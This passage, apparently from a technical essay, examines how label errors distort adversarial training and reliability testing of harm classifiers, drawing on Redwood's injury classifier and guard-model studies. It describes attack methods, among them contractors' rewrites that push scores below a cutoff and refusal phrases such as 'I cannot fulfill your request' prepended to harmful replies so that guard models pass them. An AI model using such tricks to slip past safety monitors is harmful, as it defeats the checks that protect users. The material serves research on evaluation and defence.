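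With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on a dataset where most had scored 80–90%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Later studies examined individual failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 tests that the best models of the time had nearly solved. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from errors in the answer key or badly written questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on about 21,000 questions and found 27 on which every text-generating model's answer differed from the answer key. They inspected all 27 by hand and judged 22 mislabeled and five a matter of taste.

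One of the 22 came from a test of safe behavior that asked why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The preferred reply in the answer key was about school safety in China, and the other reply pointed out that clouds are harmless. A developer who trained a model on this apparent failure would teach it to accept a nonsensical premise.

However, developers can't discard every item the models fail, because some are real failures rather than label errors. Vendrow and colleagues found that most models of early 2025 failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink." The models answered that "it" was the pen, but the intended answer, the coffee, was correct. Anyone who had dismissed the remaining failures as label errors would have missed this one.

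### Redwood's disagreement rates

Redwood's data is closer to the problem of harm labels, but its disagreement rates, 0.39% for ordinary test snippets and 10.2% for adversarial ones, need careful interpretation.

Ziegler and colleagues don't make clear how many adversarial snippets their 10.2% disagreement rate is based on. They count 351 disagreements, which would imply about 3,440 snippets, but their published table lists only 1,584 in the test set. The larger number may include snippets they later dropped. If all 351 disagreements were among the 1,584, the rate would be 22%.

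Comparing the two rates is also an unfair test of difficulty, because most ordinary snippets contain nothing that anyone would call an injury, so labelers have little to disagree about. Among ordinary snippets that at least one labeler flagged, the two labelers disagreed on 14–16%, based on 391 disagreements and about 2,450 confirmed injuries. The same calculation for adversarial snippets gives 11–12% if there were 3,440 of them and 84% were injurious, as in the published set, and 22–26% if there were 1,584.

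These figures therefore show that disagreement took up far more of the adversarial data, not that an adversarial injury was harder to judge than an ordinary one. About four of every 1,000 ordinary snippets added to a dataset will divide a pair of labelers, compared with at least 100 of every 1,000 adversarial snippets.

### Why contractors moved toward the border

Redwood's contractors also had a reason to write borderline snippets, so the rarity of real failures is only part of the explanation. The contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they would clearly label Yes, but the page didn't measure how clear the injury was. It did update the score after every edit and enforce a cutoff.

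An edit can lower the score by confusing the classifier or by making the injury milder or less certain, and the contractor can't tell from the score which one happened. A better classifier is harder to confuse, so weakening the injury becomes the easier way to lower the score. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' observation that contractors tended to write borderline snippets, particularly when attacking the more robust classifiers.

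The paper follows one attack step by step. At first, a character expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in one building, and the classifier gives the snippet a score of 67%. After 22 minutes of edits, the score is 0.26%. The bodies are now mummified, which makes it less clear that the sentence reveals a new injury, and the completion has a rambling ending about smuggling them toward a border.

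Contractors had to push even further when they wrote the test set. Their page still showed a cutoff of 5%, but the team had rescaled the scores so that this stood for a real threshold of about 0.2%. The paper prints one randomly chosen snippet for each of the four classifiers, and none of them describes a new injury directly:

- A man agrees to send a message about the weather if he manages to wound someone. Hours later, his message predicts snow.
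- A woman who has just slit someone's throat tells a companion that he made it look easy the day before.
- A man recalls the moment when his partner texted that she had lost her pregnancy.
- A visitor finds a man in bed, connected by thick cords to "care mechanisms."

The first is a real failure that a careful reader can confirm, though a hurried labeler might miss it. The third is a failure only if the definition of injury includes miscarriage. In the fourth, the man may have been injured before the scene began, so the labeler has to decide whether the completion reveals anything new.

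Labelers could not record such doubts. Because of a miscommunication with a vendor, the form for the ordinary test snippets had no "Unsure" option, and the team then removed the option for adversarial test snippets to keep the two sets consistent. Ziegler and colleagues say that labelers therefore answered Yes to many borderline snippets.

This may partly explain why labelers marked 84% of the test rewrites as injurious, compared with 62% of the training rewrites, although the test rewrites also had a stricter threshold and extra labels. Since the team counted "Unsure" as injurious in training, removing that option may have changed few verdicts, but it left no way to separate the borderline snippets from the clear failures afterwards.

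The contractors wrote borderline snippets even though the classifiers still had worse failures. After about an hour with the same rewriting tool, a member of Redwood's staff produced a completion in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier passed it. The team attributed the difference partly to researchers using tactics that the contractors didn't.

An hour is more than twice the average of 26 minutes that contractors took to defeat the final classifier. One example isn't enough to tell how long severe failures usually take to find, but if they take longer than mild ones, anyone who aims for the most snippets per day will settle for mild ones.

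This also complicates one of Redwood's signs of progress. A researcher rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 (not injurious) to 10 (a specific injury of maximum severity), without knowing which classifier each snippet had defeated. Snippets written against the later classifiers scored somewhat lower on average, which the team took as evidence that those classifiers were more robust. The later classifiers may have blocked more of the severe injuries, but the contractors may also have stopped at the first snippet that got below the classifier's cutoff, which would produce the same trend.

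### Keeping the search on real failures

Redwood's team later accepted that the contractors had only done what it asked, and that it should have rewarded them for finding the most severe failures. A developer could ask a rater who can't see the classifier's score to judge how severe and how certain the harm is, then pay contractors a bonus for examples that are rated highly.

The bonus should not be the only source of pay. A coded message about a wounding is a real failure even if it contains no gore, but contractors paid only for outputs that describe explosions would stop looking for such messages. A developer could reserve part of the budget for implied harms and require contractors to state what happened and which words show it.

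The second remedy is to have independent labelers confirm each apparent failure before anyone counts it. They should not see the score or the contractor's explanation, and they need an "unsure" option. This takes little labeling because the search has already reduced the pool. In the worked example, if the classifier misses 1% of harmful outputs, labelers would check 170 apparent failures instead of all 2,200 outputs.

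Suppose each labeler confirms 95% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 10% of the label errors. One labeler would leave 19 real failures and 15 errors, so 44% of the confirmed cases would be errors. If two labelers both had to confirm each case, and their mistakes were independent, about 18 real failures and 1.5 errors would remain, and errors would make up 8%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, errors would make up about 23%. The second labeler should therefore have different training from the first where possible, to make their mistakes less correlated.

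Guo's results suggest that real failures remain after such a check. On the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, 36 other classifiers averaged 22% accuracy. Both relabelings confirmed 444 of these photographs as correctly labeled and showing a single object. The same 36 classifiers averaged 44% on those 444, far below their 79% on all the photographs.

A developer who can't check every apparent failure can check a random sample and use it to correct an attack's reported success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "successful" verdicts that people confirm. If the reported rate is 60% and the precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 30%. The developer needs a separate precision for each kind of attack, because some cause far more false alarms than others.

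The third remedy is to retrain more often. Redwood updated its classifier only once while collecting training snippets with the rewriting tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Retraining after each small batch would have made old tricks stop working sooner and pushed contractors to look for new ones.

Confirming labels becomes more important when the classifier is retrained often, because each improvement in the classifier raises the error share of the next batch. In the worked example, two independent labelers reduce the error share to 8% when the classifier misses 1% of harmful outputs. When it misses only 0.1%, two labelers reduce the error share only to 45%, and the developer needs a third to bring it back to 8%.

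## Training on labels that contain errors

Checking apparent failures removes most of the label errors that an adversarial search collects, but some still reach the training data. A model can become more accurate than its labels if the errors are random and there is plenty of data, but it usually learns any pattern in the errors.

### Random errors tend to cancel out

Suppose 100 harmful snippets describe stabbings in much the same way, and each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. About 80 will be labeled "harmful" and 20 "acceptable." A classifier that treats the snippets alike will label all 100 harmful, correcting the labelers' 20 or so mistakes. With only five such snippets, wrong labels would outnumber right ones 5.8% of the time.

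Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, trace this model of error, in which every label is equally likely to be flipped, to Angluin and Laird (1988). Let p be the true share of harmful outputs among those of a certain kind, and r the chance that a label is wrong. The share labeled harmful is then:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from this gives:

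share labeled harmful − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

If the error rate r is below 50%, kinds of output that are usually harmful are still usually labeled harmful, so the most accurate classifier is the same as it would be with perfect labels. But the gap between the share labeled harmful and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2r. Detecting that smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% error and 25 times as many at 40%.

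In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two-choice questions about everyday physics. Three simulated labelers, some much less reliable than others, each labeled a separate part of the data. The results below are for the largest model, with the data split equally among the labelers.

| Share of wrong labels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% |
| 37% | 75.1% |
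| 50% | 52.0% |
| 63% | 26.3% |

When 37% of the training labels were wrong, the model's score fell by less than three points. At 50% it did no better than chance, and at 63% it had learned to give the wrong answer.

The guarantee applies to a classifier that blocks any output that is more likely harmful than not. Redwood used much lower thresholds, one of them about 0.2%. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, a well-calibrated classifier will give even plainly harmless text a 1% chance of being labeled harmful, so a threshold of 0.2% would block everything. The random flips don't change how the classifier ranks outputs, so the developer can fix this by raising the threshold.

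Label errors that are mostly in one direction also move a classifier's cutoff. If labelers miss 30% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones, a classifier that follows the majority of labels will pass outputs that are up to 71% likely to be harmful.

A model can also outperform the model that labeled its training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates this with a student model that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher that is 70% accurate, and reaches 75%. It attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simplified models that a student's earlier training can supply features the teacher lacks. In another simplified setting, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature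 Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so that a tenfold cut in the teacher's error cuts the student's about a hundredfold.

### Systematic errors become the rule

The argument about random errors requires r to be below 50% for each kind of output, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. If labelers almost always miss implied injuries, r is close to 100% for those injuries, and more data of the same kind won't help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much research treats label errors as purely random, although decades of work in other fields suggest that these errors often follow patterns.

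A few systematic labeling errors can make a model worse at catching harm than many random ones would. Suppose 2.4% of outputs are harmful. One team of labelers errs at random on 5% of outputs. A second team errs on only 0.5%, but always by marking outputs that imply an injury as acceptable. A model trained on the second team's labels will learn to pass about a fifth of the harmful outputs, while a model trained on enough of the first team's labels could learn to catch nearly all of them.

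*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved a version of this for simple linear models. The student's error equals the error it would have with perfect labels plus the part of its supervisors' errors that it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Li and Cai also showed that unlabeled data, however plentiful, cannot always reveal which supervisors are better for a given student. A developer choosing between sets of supervisors therefore needs some correct labels, such as those from an audit.

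*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small language models trained on arithmetic held up even when random answers replaced up to 80% of the correct ones in part of their training data. Models trained on an earlier model's answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. The 80% figure doesn't carry over to harm labels, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. An arithmetic problem has so many that the right answer can remain the most common even when most answers are wrong.

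Errors in a rare category can also go unnoticed. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a program that identifies vehicles by sound. After the researchers relabeled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, the program mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The effect is surprisingly large, since trucks made up about 3% of the data and only about a sixth of them were relabeled. The paper's general point doesn't depend on that result, because a program that fails completely on a category making up 3% of the data loses at most three points of overall accuracy.

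### A classifier that fits every wrong label

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how a classifier behaves under attack. Paleka and Sanyal studied classifiers that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Such a classifier may do well on ordinary tests because it can confine each mistake to a tiny region around the mislabeled example, but an attacker can look for those regions.

The space of possible inputs can be covered with patches small enough that an attacker can move between any two points in the same patch. If a patch contains a mislabeled training example, the classifier is wrong at that point, and the attacker can reach it from any correctly classified input of the same type in the patch. With enough data, nearly every well-populated patch will contain a mislabeled example.

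The theorem states that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable in this way, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples reaches:

(8N / r) × ln(2N / δ)

Here N is the number of patches needed to cover the inputs. With 100 patches, 1% wrong labels and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 660,000 examples. The theorem holds for any classifier and any training method, provided that inputs are points in a bounded space with a measure of distance, label errors are random and independent, and the classifier fits the training data perfectly.

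For realistic inputs, N is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples for MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Yet in earlier experiments with only 50,000 MNIST training images, wrong labels made classifiers much easier to attack. The theorem can't explain this, and they proved that nobody can greatly reduce the required number without further assumptions. They suspect that the way neural networks generalize from individual examples makes them more vulnerable than the theorem implies.

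They also compared human mistakes with random ones. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the majority vote of three human labelers was wrong about 9% of the time. A network trained to fit those labels was almost as hard to attack as one trained on the original labels, and much harder to attack than one trained with the same share of random errors. This is probably because people mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them.

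This is less reassuring for a system that must almost never fail. The experiment measured attacks that made small changes to typical pictures. Someone attacking a chatbot can start with an unusual request, the kind that people are most likely to label incorrectly.

### When an attack changes the correct label

Adversarial training can also introduce label errors into correctly labeled data. In image recognition, developers usually alter a picture slightly to fool the classifier, then train on the altered picture with the original label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that the alteration can change what the picture shows or make it ambiguous, so the original label may no longer be right. If each altered picture has a 10% chance of deserving a different label, at least about 10% of the copied labels are effectively wrong. Their lower bound on these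 errors is higher when the alterations are larger or the original pictures are more ambiguous.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on a fixed set of adversarially altered pictures began to do worse on new pictures as training continued, which is typical of training on wrong labels. Random noise up to five times as large as the adversarial changes didn't have this effect. The proposed fix is to replace each copied label with a set of probabilities from a classifier that has already had adversarial training.

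Two other image studies tested adversarial training with randomly changed labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that a network could memorize adversarial examples with completely random labels under one of the two training methods they tried, but not the other. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) flipped some labels at random during training and found that this made networks less likely to lose robustness late in training. They drew new flips on every pass through the data, so the network couldn't learn any particular mistake, whereas a labeler's error stays the same on every pass.

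It isn't clear how far these older experiments apply to language models. An attacker of an image classifier usually has to keep each pixel close to its original value, but text has no equally natural measure of distance, and changing one word can make a harmful output harmless. Language models have also already had extensive training before they learn from these labels, and developers often stop before a model has fitted every label. Longer training can still reduce accuracy. In one experiment by Ghiasvand and colleagues, training on unreliable labels for five times as long lowered accuracy on science questions from 42.3% to 40.1%.

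The warning about copied labels applies to text. Redwood's labelers marked 21% of the automatic paraphrases as injurious. If the team had labeled every paraphrase injurious because it came from an attack, about four in five of those labels would have been wrong.

### Error rates in language model training

Most recent experiments on language models use preference labels, which record which of two replies a person liked better. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed some of the labels in a set of helpfulness comparisons. They then had GPT-5 judge how often the trained model's replies beat those it had given before preference training.

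| Model and training method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, corrected DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, corrected DPO | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

The first column already contains errors, since Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of real preference labels are wrong. If the original error rate was 20%, reversing 40% of the labels at random would raise it to 44% and leave only a fifth of the original signal. Ordinary DPO still improved both models, as the theory of random errors predicts.

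Label errors that followed a pattern lowered accuracy far more than random errors did. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small model on human comparisons of chatbot replies and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly, where 50% is chance. With ordinary DPO, the model scored 63.3% on the original labels and 57.0% after 40% of them were reversed at random. When the reversals instead favored shorter replies, reversing only 10% of the labels lowered the score to 51.7%.

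*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made some preference pairs more likely than others to be reversed. Ordinary DPO got worse quickly as the share of reversed pairs rose. Methods designed for random errors did moderately well, and a method that learned which pairs were likely to be wrong did best.

All these models are small by current standards, and preferences between replies are not harm labels. The comparison between random and patterned errors probably applies to larger models and harm labels better than the percentages do.

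### Refusal wording as a false sign of safety

Training data can contain a misleading pattern even if every label is correct. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) studies guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and replies as harmful or safe. In the WildGuardMix training data, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled unharmful. A model trained on this data can learn to treat an apology as a sign that the reply is safe, without checking what comes after it.

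The researchers took 282 harmful replies and tested three refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request," at the start of each, leaving the harmful content in place. At least one refusal changed WildGuard-7B's verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.72% of cases. Without the added sentences, WildGuard-7B had labeled only 67.38% of the replies harmful, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict in only 0.71% of cases.

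More complete refusals changed more verdicts. "I cannot" alone changed 4.63% of them, a full refusal 21.35%, and a full refusal with an apology 37.72%. Refusals in the middle or at the end of a reply also changed verdicts. Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

Two guards trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it were fooled only about 5% of the time, hardly more often than by the control sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 additional safe replies, many of which explain a danger or offer an alternative instead of just refusing. The guards differ in other ways too, so the extra replies may not fully explain the result. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44% without retraining, by suppressing a small number of each guard's internal components.

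An audit of individual labels would not have found this problem. Developers can look for it by counting how often each common phrase appears with each label. They can then add examples that break the pattern, such as replies that apologize and then give dangerous instructions. Adversarial search should produce such replies, if labelers read past the apology.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to change the loss, the score that training tries to minimize. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes cDPO, which trains a model toward less than full confidence in each label, and rDPO, which uses an estimate of the error rate to remove its expected effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, cDPO did about as well as ordinary DPO on average, while rDPO did better. Their own loss is:

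−ln[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)]

Here Δ measures how strongly the model favors the labeled answer, and a is r / (1 − r). If r is 0, this is the ordinary loss. Otherwise, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little influence, because it is probably wrong.

This is risky in adversarial training, where the most valuable examples are those that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful snippet only a 0.7% chance of being harmful. With the ordinary loss, the snippet's influence on the classifier's training is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. With Wang and colleagues' loss set for 20% error, it is 0.02 out of a maximum of 0.33. Their theory also assumes that every comparison has one certain answer, so it treats sincere disagreement over a borderline case as error.

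Methods that protect against label errors can also reduce performance when errors are less common. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), a family of robust methods tended to do worse than ordinary training at a noise level of 0.3 and better at 0.6. Methods built for random errors can fail on errors that follow a pattern. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, one such method did worse than ordinary DPO once label reversals based on length reached 20%.

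Dropping suspect labels is simpler but also discards correct ones. Cho and colleagues' method reduces the influence of comparisons that seem unstable during training. When they reversed 20% of labels at random, the least trusted fifth of the data contained 30.1% reversed labels. Dropping that fifth would discard about 70 correct labels for every 30 wrong ones and lower the error rate only from 20% to 17.5%.

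*RLTHF* (2025) reversed suspect labels instead, changing 25% of one preference dataset and 20% of another. Models trained on the changed labels improved more, so the method apparently corrected more labels than it made wrong. In adversarial training, however, reversing a label could turn a confirmed failure into an example of acceptable text.

A third option is to train on every vote instead of one reference label per item. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real crowd workers' judgments of Wikipedia comments. They made the problem harder by using only the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. Their method, REALM, treats each vote as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and estimates the proportions for each worker during training.

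| Training labels | Accuracy on personal attacks | Accuracy on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% |
| Every vote, counted equally | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| Every vote, weighted by estimated reliability | 93.5% | 73.1% |

Keeping every vote helped with toxicity but not with personal attacks. Estimating each labeler's reliability helped with both, and it reached 92.4% on personal attacks with only one label per comment. It made almost no difference on a dataset labeled by trained raters of similar quality. The method requires a record of who gave each label and, like Dawid–Skene, would probably overestimate the reliability of labelers who share a mistake.

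Counting "unsure" as harmful, as Redwood did, reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Suppose labelers are unsure about 500 of 100,000 snippets, and 100 of those 500 are harmful. If 2,400 snippets are harmful in total and the other labels are correct, the rule prevents 100 false negatives but makes 14% of the "harmful" labels wrong. Redwood could tolerate the extra false positives, but a chatbot trained this way might refuse many legitimate requests. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of this rule.

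None of these methods can supply the right answer where labelers consistently gave the wrong one, so a developer needs new labels for those cases. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes systems that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Their accuracy had stayed at 79–83% for a decade. Retraining three of them on labels from a frontier AI model, with no other change, raised their scores by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled.

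A developer who can afford only a few thousand new harm labels should start by relabeling the items where the classifier and the existing label disagree most. A loss function corrected for label errors would give these items almost no weight.

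## What reliability can be shown with imperfect labels

A developer who wants to claim that a trained system almost never fails has to count its failures, and people have to judge which outputs are failures. If real failures are rarer than labeling mistakes, the count mostly measures the mistakes.

### Why the observed rate is misleading

Let F be the true failure rate, m the share of harmful outputs that labelers miss, and f the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly flag. The share of all outputs that they flag is then:

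observed failure rate = F(1 − m) + (1 − F)f

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 outputs. Labelers judge a million of its outputs, miss 10% of the failures and wrongly flag one acceptable output in 1,000.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Acceptable outputs | 999,990 | 1,000 | 998,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,009 | 998,991 |

The observed failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. A perfect system would also have received about 1,000 flags, and chance could move that number by 60 in either direction, so the developer can't tell the two systems apart by counting flags. Label error creates an error floor, a failure rate below which no one can show that a system is reliable.

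In theory, the developer can correct for the false alarms in the same way as for auditors' mistakes, by subtracting f from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − m − f. This works only if the developer knows f very precisely. In the example, where f is 0.1%, a developer who estimates it at 0.099% will calculate a failure rate of 2.1 in 100,000, twice the true rate, and one who estimates it at 0.101% will get a negative number. Measuring f to within 1% of its value would take about 38 million outputs already known to be acceptable.

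*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites epidemiology research showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. It also notes that researchers routinely report AI judges' scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. At very low failure rates, such an interval will usually include zero.

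Pinterest uses these formulas to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the AI labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes the labeler mainly to avoid false alarms. If the measured rate suddenly rises, staff have the same items labeled again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

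### Reviewing everything that labelers flag

Reviewing the flagged outputs is much more practical than subtracting an estimate, because the example has only 1,009 to review. If careful reviewers uphold the flags on 95% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms, about 9 real failures and 10 false alarms remain. A second independent review would remove nearly all of those 10 false alarms.

However, the failure that the labelers missed is among the 998,991 outputs they passed, so no reviewer will see it. To look for it, the developer would have to pay for almost a million more labels. The new labelers would have a 90% chance of catching it if their mistakes were independent of the first team's, but they would also raise about 1,000 new false alarms.

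### How many outputs a claim requires

Suppose reviewers confirm no failures in a random sample of n outputs. Each output had a probability of F(1 − m) of being a failure that labelers would catch, so the chance of confirming none is about e^(−nF(1 − m)). This chance is 5% when nF(1 − m) is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate:

F ≤ 3 / (n(1 − m))

The table shows how many outputs must pass without a confirmed failure.

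| Claimed maximum failure rate | No misses | 10% missed | 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 333,000 | 429,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.3 million | 4.3 million |

At $0.50 per label, 333,000 labels would cost about $167,000. If reviewers confirmed one failure, the developer would need about 527,000 outputs for the same bound.

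The developer can estimate the miss rate, m, by hiding known failures among the real outputs. If labelers catch 90 of 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, so a cautious developer would collect about 360,000 outputs instead of the 333,000 needed at a 10% miss rate.

The hidden failures should also be rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets were rare. A miss rate measured on a test set full of harmful outputs will probably underestimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

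Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes far more data than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million outputs.

They made testing more efficient by using patterns in the failures. On one template for school math problems, for example, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their method repeatedly shifts the sample toward inputs like those that have already caused failures, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. If a type of input makes up 1% of ordinary use and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

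In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. It also showed that one model failed 2.4 times as often as another, although both answered more than 99.9% of the problems correctly. But a program could check every answer to these problems. With human labels, false alarms could bias the sample toward mislabeled outputs, and the method could not detect failures that labelers never recognize.

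### Misses that no sample can reveal

The bound assumes that labelers have the same chance of catching every failure, independently each time. Suppose they never recognize threats written in code, and the system produces one such threat in every 10,000 outputs. A sample of 333,000 would contain about 33 of these threats, all labeled acceptable. The developer would claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 when the true rate was at least ten times that. A larger sample would lower the claimed rate further without revealing any of the threats, and adding labelers who also miss them wouldn't help.

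The miss rate for some kinds of failure can be 100%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check's result would suggest that fewer than 3% of conversations had a defect only if the check caught every defect.

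The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check never used them. The judge's scoring form had no category for shopping cart or order confirmation errors, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about them under "brand voice." Human labelers could also fail to record a harm correctly if their form had no category for it.

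For defects the check could not catch, m is 1, so the formula for the upper bound divides by zero. No number of passed conversations would have supported a claim about those defects.

### Redwood's test set

Ziegler and colleagues tested four versions of their classifier on 100,033 random snippets. Labelers had marked 2,447 of the snippets as injurious, and each version missed two or three of those.

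| Training data included | Injuries missed | Estimated failures per 100,000 completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| Manual attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| Manual attacks and paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| All of these and tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The system kept generating completions until the classifier accepted one, so prompts with many rejected completions appeared too rarely among the accepted test snippets. To correct for this, the team gave each snippet a weight of 1 to 100 when calculating the estimates in the third column. They warned that the intervals were probably too narrow, because the sample could easily have missed a few heavily weighted failures.

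The test could not rank the classifiers, because the best and worst counts differed by one snippet. If two classifiers' true miss rates were 2 and 3 per 2,447 injuries, and their misses were independent, the team would have needed about 4 million random snippets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have needed fewer if both classifiers mostly missed the same snippets. The team also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses were more common, and still found no meaningful difference.

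The test was also far too small to verify the goal Surge AI had described, one miss in 100,000 injuries. Even a classifier that caught all 2,447 injurious snippets could have had a true miss rate of up to 123 in 100,000. Verifying the goal would have required a classifier to catch about 300,000 injurious snippets without a miss, and finding that many would have meant labeling about 12 million random snippets.

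Label errors add to this uncertainty. The two labelers disagreed on 391 snippets, more than a hundred times the number of misses. If each labeler overlooked 5% of injuries and their mistakes were independent, both would have overlooked about 6 of the same injuries. With a correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes, that number would be about 41. A classifier that also missed two of these injuries would have had twice as many misses as the team counted.

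Labelers probably made the opposite error, marking harmless snippets as injurious, less often. The classifiers passed about three-quarters of harmless text, so if labelers had mislabeled many plainly harmless snippets this way, most would have appeared as misses.

Across the four classifiers, there were only four distinct misses.

| Completion | Versions that passed it | Researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
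| Storm tells Logan he didn't look so good last time | Final version only | Probably injurious, but he may have been drunk |
| After a fight, someone with a cut arm hears that a person will have to stay for a couple of nights | Manual attacks only | Arguably reveals a worse injury, but has other readings |
| A woman who won't die forgotten sighs, "Not like Alex." | All except the final version | Clearly injurious |
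| A character is told to remember a past life | All four | Technically injurious, because it implies an earlier death |

If only the clear case counts, the final classifier missed no injuries and each of the others missed one. This apparent improvement depends entirely on the snippet about Alex. The final classifier was also the only one to pass the snippet about Logan, so a slightly different ruling on that snippet would cancel its advantage.

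### Cleaning a test to expose real failures

In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 language model tests so that any remaining errors would be real model errors. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

| Test | Questions kept | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
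|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 273 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 274 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 164 of 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 195 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions caused most of the apparent model errors on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0, but very few on Winograd. Developers had often treated the last few errors on such tests as noise, so real weaknesses went unnoticed. One model, asked how many six-seat buses a school needed, correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems written to have prime numbers as answers. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85% of the time.

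These models are old, but the approach would suit harm testing. After confirming one failure, a developer can write variations on it and measure how often the system fails on those. A few dozen labels are enough to detect a 20% failure rate, even if such requests are very rare in ordinary use.

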